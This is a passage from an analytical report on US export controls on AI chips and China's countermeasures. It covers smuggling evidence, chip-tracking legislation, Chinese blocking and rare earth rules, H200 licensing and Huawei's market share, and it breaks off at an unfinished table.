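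Investigators who follow individual shipments find far fewer chips. C4ADS, a nonprofit that uses public records to study illicit trade, examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million in restricted Nvidia processors on routes toward China, according to Tom's Hardware. That is equivalent to about 540 H100s at $25,000 each. The figure is best read as a minimum because it omits shipments whose contents or buyers were well hidden. Megaspeed bought far more, but its purchases are not evidence of diversion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that his company studied Megaspeed's deployments and counted every processor.

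Criminal cases provide better evidence, but about fewer chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors described a plot to send 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is about $283,000 each, close to the price of an eight-chip server, so the 600 items were probably servers containing about 4,800 chips in total. Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, cited in The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

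These figures are good evidence that diversion is a real problem, but they do not show how much the bill would reduce it. The bill excludes gaming cards, and C4ADS found processors from a series that Nvidia also uses in such cards. Smugglers could switch to products without tracking or to chips that left the factory before the rule took effect. The bill's clearest benefit would be earlier warning. If a chip stopped responding, BIS would have a reason to visit that month, whereas an inspector who arrives a year after a sale may find the chips gone.

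BIS would need enough people to make those visits. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the version a House committee approved in March would require ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. If BIS monitored 100,000 chips and 1 percent failed a check each month for innocent reasons such as power cuts, it would have 1,000 cases a month, or 100 for each new employee. Grouping chips by server and giving operators time to fix faults would reduce the work, but a high false alarm rate could recreate the inspection backlog of the 1990s.

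### Feasibility, kill switches and trust

Nvidia and other members of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's main lobby group, have objected that tracking is untested and may not be technically feasible. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that people can easily falsify the location a device reports or the one investigators infer from its network connections. It also describes methods based on delay as complex and often too unreliable to find a precise location.

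Supporters can answer the objection about precision well, because BIS often needs only to know that a chip is not in China, and the Johor example shows that a rough distance can be enough. The objection is stronger for Vietnam and for older chips without a secure key. The June text addresses some of these problems by allowing audits and signed statements, and by not requiring physical changes to hardware for location checks. But audits and statements rely on people, and tracking was supposed to reduce that reliance.

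Nvidia's own software has weakened the industry's case, because the company can hardly argue that tracking is impossible while requiring its customers to install tracking software. It can still argue that a voluntary product differs from a legal duty to make tracking work on every exported data center chip, even when buyers want to defeat it.

A second objection concerns "kill switches", functions that would let someone disable a chip remotely. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had none and should have none, because hackers could exploit a deliberate weakness. Checking a chip's location does not require the ability to turn it off, and Fleet Intelligence cannot turn chips off. The June bill says that nothing in it directs the secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. This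 wording does not ban such requirements, so a future secretary might claim the power to impose them under another law. The planned studies of ways to prevent unauthorized use will also worry customers who expect stricter requirements later.

A few days before Reber wrote, on 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker AI chip designed for China to stay within American limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It told the company to explain the risks and supply documents, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a way to control them remotely.

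Congress had not passed the bill, and Washington had agreed only weeks earlier to let Nvidia resume H20 sales. The summons therefore shows that a proposal alone can make customers suspicious of chips already on sale, or give a government an excuse to discourage their purchase. It is weaker evidence of how buyers elsewhere would react, because Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to use domestic chips. But Reuters gave the suspicion some support that August, when it reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers. The trackers followed the shipments in transit and were not part of the chips.

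Customers in friendly countries have a more practical worry. Fleet Intelligence can show how heavily they use their processors and how much power they draw, as well as where the machines are. A cloud company may not want Nvidia to know when its business is slow, since Nvidia also decides who gets scarce chips. Nvidia responds that customers install the program themselves and can inspect its code, and that the program cannot change how a chip behaves. A system that sent only signed replies to location checks would reveal much less. Under the June text, the department must prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops stronger mechanisms, but the text does not specify a method.

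The secretary could waive the bill's requirements if tracking unduly burdened American competitiveness and was inconsistent with national security, and if other export controls could not deal with foreign chips without tracking. The secretary would have to give Congress detailed figures at least 30 days before issuing a waiver. This would let the government drop the requirements if foreign buyers began to prefer Huawei's processors, although those buyers might have changed suppliers by then.

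### The three bills in the defense package

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the vote came a week after a Supermicro co-founder was indicted on charges of diverting Nvidia processors. Supporters then tried to attach the measure to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

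In July, Senator Jim Banks secured a place in the Senate's defense bill for his AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By 11 November, the Senate bill also contained the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, The Korea Times reported. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) noted that the House had passed its defense bill on 22 July without comparable provisions. The Senate had failed on 14 July to get enough votes to begin debating its own bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

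Scrutiny of Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed changed the politics of chip restrictions in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that both Republican speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. Democrats had also just won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that begins in January, so Republican leaders who wanted to shape the restrictions had a reason to act before then.

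On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve including all three measures. The White House usually lobbies for last changes while negotiators reconcile the House and Senate versions, and the three bills had remained largely intact through this stage. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had succeeded in getting another chip measure removed from the defense bill. Eastland's sources expected Congress to release the final package within days. As of her report on 4 December, it was not yet public and neither chamber had voted on it. If both chambers pass it, it goes to the president, who had not publicly endorsed the three bills by mid-November.

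## China's own extraterritorial controls and countermeasures

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that companies anywhere in the world might break US law by buying or using Huawei's Ascend AI processors. The warning relied on General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which bars anyone from buying, selling, using, financing or servicing an item knowing that someone has broken the regulations in connection with it. Since 2020, foundries that use American machines have needed a license to make chips for Huawei, and BIS presumed that the makers of the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably not obtained one. A bank in Dubai could therefore need American permission to run its software on these chips, even if it bought them from a Chinese company.

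BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere violated US export controls, then changed the announcement to a warning about risks. China's Commerce Ministry replied on 21 May that the United States was trying to impose a global ban on advanced Chinese chips. Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reports that the ministry also said anyone who implemented the American measures, or helped to, might be breaking Chinese law. The Dubai bank risked an American penalty if it used the chips and a Chinese one if it refused them because of the BIS guidance. It could avoid the Chinese penalty fairly easily by not giving its reasons, since a customer is free to prefer another supplier.

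### Chinese laws against helping foreign controls

The main law behind the ministry's threat was the National People's Congress Standing Committee's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (*中华人民共和国反外国制裁法*, 2021). It lets government departments list people and organizations that directly or indirectly take part in making or applying discriminatory measures against China. Officials can also act against a listed person's close relatives, a listed organization's senior managers, and other organizations they control. Penalties include entry bans and frozen property. Under the 2025 implementing rules (*实施《中华人民共和国反外国制裁法》的规定*), property includes intellectual property and money owed to the listed party, so a foreign chip company with no factory in China could still lose control of its Chinese patents or of payments due from its Chinese customers.

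China had issued a blocking law five months earlier, in January 2021, partly modeled on the European Union's. CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026) explains how these Blocking Rules work:

1. A Chinese company that runs into an improper foreign restriction must report it to the Commerce Ministry within 30 days.
2. Officials assess whether the foreign measure breaks international law and harms Chinese interests.
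3. The ministry may then order people not to recognize, apply or obey the measure.
4. A Chinese company that cannot follow the order may ask for an exemption, and the ministry must answer within 30 days of accepting the request.
5. If another company obeys the foreign measure anyway, a Chinese company that suffers a loss can sue it in a Chinese court.

The Blocking Rules cover only foreign measures that restrict Chinese companies' business with third countries. They do not cover an American ban on shipping chips from California to Shanghai, but they were written for measures such as an American limit on what a Malaysian data center may rent to a Chinese company.

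In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added two decrees. Under Decree 834, officials can investigate and penalize foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese ones. The decree also bans collecting supply-chain information in China in violation of Chinese law. Decree 835 gives the Ministry of Justice a wider blocking power. Once the ministry declares a foreign measure unlawful, nobody may help apply it, and foreign companies that do can be put on a "malicious entity list". Jones Day's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) notes that Decree 835 also introduced possible criminal liability, which the earlier laws did not expressly include.

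In Decree 835, China also claims the kind of extraterritorial power it objects to. Article 4 allows the Chinese government to regulate conduct abroad that has an "appropriate nexus" to China, according to the bilingual text of Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). The decree does not define this nexus, so officials have as much room to interpret it as BIS has claimed for itself.

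### How China has enforced them

| Instrument | Main target | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | Foreign companies that cut off or discriminate against Chinese ones | 3 listings in 2024, 67 in 2025 |
| Blocking Rules (2021) | Foreign measures that restrict Chinese business with third countries | First order in May 2026 |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Anyone who helps make or apply measures against China | Regular listings, including seven US-based organizations in August 2026 |
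| Decree 835 (2026) | Improper foreign jurisdiction more generally | Two findings, both against the EU, by August 2026 |

The Commerce Ministry issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026, in a dispute over oil rather than chips. It ordered people not to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese refining companies. The United States had frozen the companies' assets and banned transactions with them because they allegedly traded in Iranian oil, as Yilmaz (2026) reports in *China orders non-compliance with US sanctions on 5 firms*. A bank in China that holds a refinery's account now risks a fine and a lawsuit at home if it closes the account because of the sanctions, and risks losing access to dollars if it doesn't.

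The ministry has also penalized several organizations that gather information. In October 2025 it put TechInsights on the Unreliable Entity List and barred Chinese organizations from sharing data with the firm. Analysts at TechInsights, which is Canadian, had found TSMC silicon in a Huawei processor. In August 2026 the ministry penalized Altana Technologies and Verité, which trace or audit supply chains, along with four other organizations that it accused of supporting American sanctions over Xinjiang, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026).

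Both findings under Decree 835 also involve demands for information. The European Commission was examining whether foreign subsidies had helped Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and the online retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy the German chain Ceconomy. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026) explains that the Ministry of Justice objected to "extensive and unnecessary" requests for information about business inside China, without specifying which ones, but did not dispute the Commission's right to review the JD.com deal. By August the ministry had not publicly used the decree's stronger tools, which are the malicious entity list and orders to particular companies.

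The same reasoning could apply to the American rule of November 2026, under which a data center's customer checks must cover Chinese ownership and control. If the Ministry of Justice declared those checks unlawful, a Chinese company renting chips in Johor could need the ministry's permission to tell the data center who owns it. But if the data center could not satisfy its own supplier, the supplier would probably stop shipping. The order would stop information from reaching Washington but could also leave the Chinese company without chips, so a blocking law works better when the company it protects can manage without the foreign product.

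### The rare earth rules of October 2025

China has more power where foreign companies depend on its materials. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and some chipmaking materials. On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS extended Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries, China's Commerce Ministry announced rare earth controls that would require foreign companies to get Chinese licenses even for some shipments between two other countries. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* (2025) calls this the first time the ministry had imposed such a requirement.

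Under Notice No. 61, which CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) translates, a foreign company would need a license to export a listed item in any of three cases:

- It was made abroad and contained listed Chinese rare earth materials worth at least 0.1 percent of its value.
- It was made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or for making magnets.
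- It came from China in the first place.

A Japanese company selling a $50,000 magnet assembly to a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines would have to ask Beijing for permission to ship it if the assembly was on China's control list and contained $50 worth of Chinese dysprosium.

The ministry would normally refuse licenses for military users and for listed companies and their majority-owned subsidiaries. It would decide case by case on items for

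- logic chips made with 14-nanometer or finer processes,
- memory chips with 256 or more layers,
- the equipment and materials used to make or test such chips, and
- AI research with potential military uses.

This arrangement closely follows the American one.

| Feature | United States | China's October 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Content in a foreign product | Controlled if US content exceeds 25 percent of value, or 10 percent for a few destinations; no allowance for some chips and tools | Controlled if listed Chinese materials reach 0.1 percent of value |
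| Foreign production | Direct product rules cover items made with US technology or software, or in plants that depend on them | Covers listed items made with Chinese rare earth technology |
| Resale abroad | US-origin items remain controlled | Listed Chinese-origin items remain controlled |
| Subsidiaries | At least half owned by listed parties (suspended in November 2025) | At least half owned by listed parties |
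| Citizens abroad | Americans may not help advanced chip plants in China without a license | Chinese citizens may not help foreign rare earth projects without permission |
| Destinations | Depends on the item, country and user; many allies exempt | Every country outside China |
| Advanced chips | Logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or finer; flash memory with 128 or more layers | Logic chips at 14 nanometers or finer; memory with 256 or more layers |

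Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) describes the first two provisions as Chinese versions of the de minimis and direct product rules. Their legal basis slightly predates the dispute with BIS. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* (2025) traces it to Article 49 of China's regulations on dual-use goods, which the ministry was applying for the first time. Chinese officials had therefore prepared this power before the subsidiary rule gave them an occasion to use it.

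China's content threshold is 0.1 percent, compared with the usual American threshold of 25 percent. A magnet contains so little dysprosium by value that a 25 percent threshold would have covered almost nothing. But the low threshold makes compliance much harder, because a manufacturer may not know which country refined a few dollars' worth of metal that it bought through several dealers. American law creates similar problems when a cheap chip brings a foreign etching machine under US control, but BIS exempts exporters in 33 countries from that rule's license requirement. The Chinese notice had no list of exempt countries, and a government could not spare its companies by adopting matching controls.

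The technology provision was narrower than its model, the US direct product rule, which can cover a chip if any essential machine in the plant that made it is American. The Chinese provision covered listed rare earth items and a short list of technologies, most of them several steps away from a finished AI chip. CSET, though, describes the notice as covering semiconductor and AI devices that contain magnets or sputtering targets (blocks of material used to deposit thin films on chips) made with the controlled rare earths. It is unclear how far officials would have traced those materials into finished electronics, since they never had to apply the provisions on foreign-made goods. The controls on items of Chinese origin started at once, while the rest were due to start on 1 December 2025 (Mayer Brown, 2025).

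Three weeks after the announcement, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce at Busan in South Korea. On 7 November the ministry suspended the October rules for a year, and the governments have since extended the pause to 10 January 2027. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) lists 11 January as the new starting date, so the rules will take effect automatically if nobody acts. The suspension did not cover the April 2025 license requirement for exports of seven rare earths and their magnets. Beijing can still slow deliveries to a particular country by taking longer to issue those licenses.

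### Nexperia between the two systems

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, was caught between American and Chinese controls that same October. It makes cheap, simple parts, such as diodes and transistors, that carmakers use by the hundred. It makes most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70 percent of its output to China to be cut and packaged.

BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. The subsidiary rule extended the same restrictions to Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia on 29 September 2025. The next day, the Dutch minister of economic affairs used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. An Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, in early October.

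On 4 October, China's Commerce Ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts. Within weeks, carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America were warning of shortages, and Honda cut production. The ministry used an ordinary export control rather than a blocking order. The control worked quickly because the factories were in China, so officials could stop the parts at the border without needing any foreign company to cooperate.

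The Dutch government denied acting for Washington and said it feared that Nexperia's management was moving technology and production out of Europe. But court papers show that American officials told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption from the coming restrictions. The government may have acted for both reasons. Zhang's conduct worried the company's European managers, who took the case to court, and the American rule made it urgent for the Netherlands to show that Nexperia was independent of Wingtech.

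China began to allow exports again after the Busan meeting. The United States suspended the subsidiary rule, which had been in force for about six weeks, on 10 November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. By then, Nexperia's Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, and the rule had led the company's European and Chinese operations to start looking for separate suppliers. Each side accused the other of breaking up the company, and the court fight for control continued into 2026.

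The Netherlands could back down more easily than Nexperia's customers could, because no American law required it to take over the company's decisions. It has less choice with ASML. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, the Dutch government will have to restrict ASML further or let Washington do it, and China could respond to either by withholding materials from Dutch industry.

### Beijing's answer to the November 2026 rule

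On 17 November, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new limits on renting chips "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised necessary measures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and said it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, the state newspaper Global Times reports.

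The accusation uses almost the same terms that define the scope of the Blocking Rules, so it could later serve as the basis for a blocking order. In the short run, the ministry could have retaliated more simply by letting its suspension of an earlier export ban lapse. It had imposed the ban in December 2024 in response to American chip controls, barring exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and threatening to punish companies in other countries that passed the materials on. The suspension ran until 27 November 2026, eight days after the American rule took effect.

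On 24 November the ministry extended its pause on the US minerals ban until 27 January 2027, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen in between, on the day the American rule took effect. Neither government has announced an agreement on chips from the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account of the talks. Chinese officials quoted Xi as saying that the two sides should prevent escalation over differences they could not yet resolve. China also has a complaint against the chip controls at the World Trade Organization, but it is unlikely to bring quick relief.

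### Minerals in exchange for restraint on chips

Since Busan, the two governments have relied on what The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) calls a tacit understanding that Washington will hold off on new technology restrictions and China will keep exporting critical minerals. Each government can damage industries that the other cannot quickly rebuild. China makes 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and the United States and its allies control the machines and software used to produce leading AI chips.

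Because the understanding is unwritten, the two sides can disagree about what breaks it. American officials complain that rare earth magnets arrive more slowly than they expected. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics says that Washington presents the November rule as closing loopholes in old controls, but that China could treat it as a new restriction. The rule's effect makes the Chinese view easier to defend, since in October a Chinese company could lawfully rent 2,000 H100s from many foreign data centers, and the same rental now requires a license.

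China has a good deal to lose from the rule. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, had forecast that rented foreign data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. The rule does not remove all of the rented computing power, because Chinese companies can still rent below the limit, run recommender systems abroad and use data centers in the United States, and BIS may grant some licenses.

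Beijing has several reasons to delay retaliation. Cutting off minerals hurts most the first time, because customers then pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. CTILS notes that the United States and the European Union signed a memorandum in April 2026 to reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths and other critical minerals. A second cutoff would give them a reason to spend faster. China also needs time to replace American technology. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says it aims to do so in two to three years, and Chinese authorities already discourage some purchases of Nvidia chips. Retaliating now could bring tighter limits on chipmaking machines before domestic toolmakers are ready. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit says Beijing also regards Trump as a check on officials and lawmakers who want tougher policies.

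The United States has also held back. CNA cites American press reports that Trump postponed tougher chip limits before the summit, and he told reporters that nobody would want to insult China just before arriving. His administration learned in 2025 how quickly a shortage of magnets could stop factories, and new refineries take years to build. Because neither side's restraint depends on trust, it is more durable than it might appear from the friendly scenes in Shenzhen, but it will weaken as each country finds substitutes for what the other can withhold.

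China has continued to impose smaller measures during the truce. In June 2026 it banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American companies, including the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth (Tao and Qi, 2026, *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*). The ban also forbids companies in other countries to pass such goods from China on to the ten firms, much as the Entity List does for American goods. These smaller measures let Beijing respond to American listings without cutting off a whole industry.

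China would find it harder to answer the MATCH Act that way. Lee calls restrictions of that kind a "pretty big red line" for China. If Congress passes the bill with the defense package in December, China's pauses on two of its own measures will end only weeks later. The pause on the October rare earth rules ends on 10 January, along with the tariff truce, and the pause on the minerals ban ends on 27 January. China could retaliate without a new law or even an announcement, because both measures return unless the ministry extends the pauses again.

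## Chip sales to China and the growth of a separate Chinese supply chain

How long China can resist American pressure depends largely on how soon it can do without American chips. Since 2025 the US government has blocked, allowed and taxed sales to China of chips weaker than the best American ones, and the Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying the chips that the US allows. Meanwhile, Huawei and other Chinese designers have greatly increased their processor sales in China. But a Chinese processor may contain Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory, so a large market share for Chinese designers does not prove that China has a separate supply chain.

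### The H20 in 2025

The H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the US export rule of October 2023, has a TPP of 2,368, about 15 percent of the H100's. But its memory is faster than the H100's, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second. Memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model answers users, because the chip has to keep rereading the model's weights, so the H20 is more useful for running models than its TPP suggests.

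In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. The government reversed its position in July and agreed in August to license the chip in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to use the H20 because of alleged security problems, over which its internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia. Some analysts saw this as a tactic to obtain a better chip, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China*. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

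Officials including Secretary of State Marco Rubio blocked a proposal to sell China a less powerful version of Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation of chips. But on 8 December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. Measured by total processing performance (TPP) alone, it is 6.7 times as powerful.

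### The conditions of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formalized the new policy on 15 January. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, so BIS seems to have chosen the limit to fit chips already on sale. A chip also had to be on the American market when the rule appeared, so a company cannot qualify by designing a new chip just under the limit.

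BIS reviews applications for these chips case by case if the exporter meets several conditions:

- *Volume.* The combined TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch.
- *American supply.* Sales to China may not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips for American users.
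- *Testing.* An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment there, though it may test a sample instead of each chip.
- *End users.* The exporter must rule out military users and describe how the buyer checks its own customers.
- *Remote users.* The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The buyer may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application without BIS's permission.

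If AMD had shipped 400,000 MI325Xs to American customers, it could ship 200,000 to China. The cap depends on past American sales of the same product, so it grows slowly once American customers move to newer chips.

The more lenient review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and applications to ship it directly from there to Shanghai still face a presumption of denial. The chip must first go to the United States, where the government charges a 25 percent tariff, and can go on to China after testing. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government taxes the chips when they enter the United States.

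BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could therefore get a license for H200s in Beijing more easily than for the same chips in Malaysia, where they would be easier for American officials to inspect.

The duty to list remote users came ten months before the November rule on renting chips abroad. This duty is awkward for a company like Alibaba, which rents computing power to many businesses and would have to send their names to a foreign government through its supplier. Beijing could object to that disclosure even if it welcomed the chips.

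### Approved, delivered and installed

Mast used his powers as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to publish the licensing records on 19 November 2026. Press reports focused mostly on the number of chips approved, which is much larger than the number known to have reached Chinese companies.

| Stage | Number or value | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3.4 million chips | December 2025 to May 2026 |
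| Approved | 879,868 chips | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Delivered | None by May, very few by July | 2026 |
| Sold by Nvidia under license | $2.4 billion of Hopper products | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | Reported in November 2026 |
| Obtained by users | About 10,000 H200s each at several large internet companies | Reported in November 2026 |
| Installed | No public count | |

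BIS approved about a quarter of the chips companies had requested. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as companies with alleged military links. Together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. The former official Chris McGuire questioned whether the Commerce Department had reviewed the security risks seriously. The department answered that the January rule had added significant national security requirements. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, lists further approvals for ByteDance and the ride-hailing company Didi, and notes that the records mark these orders as "not shipped".

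No H200 had reached a Chinese buyer by May, and in July the BIS head, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Sales then picked up. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, reported $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales to China for the latest quarter, but said "we are no longer shipping" such products there (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). The sales were about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue. The H200's share of them is unknown because the Hopper generation includes other chips (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

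Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia was under heavy political pressure at home over Megaspeed, but it also had trouble getting chips into China. The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips would already have needed American licenses.

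The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, more than six times the Hopper sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. At that price, those sales would amount to fewer than 100,000 H200s, which fits better with reports of about 10,000 at each of several companies. Some of the chips in Hong Kong may belong to sellers who have not yet recorded a sale, or the estimate may be too high.

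### What the AI Overwatch Act would change

BIS could replace the January policy with another rule at any time. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three bills that congressional leaders have cleared for the annual defense package, would put limits on chip sales to China into law. Mast's committee approved his version 42–2 in January 2026, with one member voting present, although a prominent opponent of the policy was in the White House, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

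The fullest House text is Mast's amendment of June 2026. BIS would have to refuse every license to send China a "restricted" chip. A data center chip is restricted if it has

- a TPP of 21,000 or more,
- a TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 21 or more, or
- much lower scores, such as a TPP of 4,800, if its maker first marketed it after 1 January 2026.

The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of about 19.4, and it has been on sale since before 2026, so it is not restricted. The B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is restricted. The date test would make it pointless for Nvidia to respond as it did to the earlier rules, by designing another powerful chip for China.

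For weaker chips, including the H200, BIS would have to send Congress each proposed license at least 30 days before approving it, with the buyer's name and an analysis of the risks. Congress could stop the sale with a joint resolution, which the president could veto. The text also cancels existing licenses and bars new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Department submits an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". It sets no deadline for the strategy, so the department could end this pause quickly or let it continue for years. The text covers the H20 too, because it adds a memory bandwidth threshold that the chip easily exceeds.

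Banks's Senate version is milder. According to a summary from his office, published by WBIW, it extends the ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months and prohibits blanket approvals. Before licensing weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the sales would not reduce American supply or give unauthorized parties remote access. Eastland reports that the bill cleared for the defense package is also meant to block Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and includes provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. Without the final text, it is unclear whether existing H200 licenses would remain valid.

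Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so a ban would change little at first. But it would prevent him or his officials from offering the chips to Xi in a later bargain, as Trump did with the H200.

### Who supplies China's processors

The most quoted measure of Chinese progress is the market research firm IDC's figure for Huawei's shipments, which is 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026. Reuters saw the IDC report, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Huawei has not published this count, and articles that repeat IDC's figure are not independent evidence.

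| Supplier | Share of accelerators shipped in China, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% (678,000 chips) |
| Huawei | 28% (572,000 chips) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |
| Others | 19% |

The five named Chinese suppliers had 47 percent of a market of about 2 million chips. The "others" include some of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks and presumably AMD, so the full Chinese share is between 47 and 66 percent. Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent from a year earlier, which implies they were about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025.

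IDC's numbers conflict with official US estimates. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but IDC counts more than 300,000 in the first six months. IDC may include smaller processors that Kessler left out, or Huawei may have used silicon it had stockpiled. American officials may also have underestimated how much Huawei's factories could produce.

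IDC's figure of 678,000 for Nvidia is just as puzzling. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang has said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. No H200s had arrived by May. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. Graphics cards with modest computing power could make up many of the 678,000.

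Unit counts are a poor guide to computing power for the same reason. When Huawei announced its current Ascend 950PR, it gave a speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,000 × 8 = 8,000 TPP.

The H200's TPP is 15,832, so one H200 has nearly the computing power of two 950PRs. The older Ascend 910C, which joins two large pieces of silicon, has more computing power than the 950PR, with about 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second and a TPP of 12,032. That is 76 percent of the H100's TPP, but the gap is probably wider in practice. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, puts the 910C at 60 to 70 percent of the H100's performance in running language models.

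Multiplying IDC's totals by the TPP of different chips shows how much the product mix matters.

| Assumption | Combined TPP |
|---|---|
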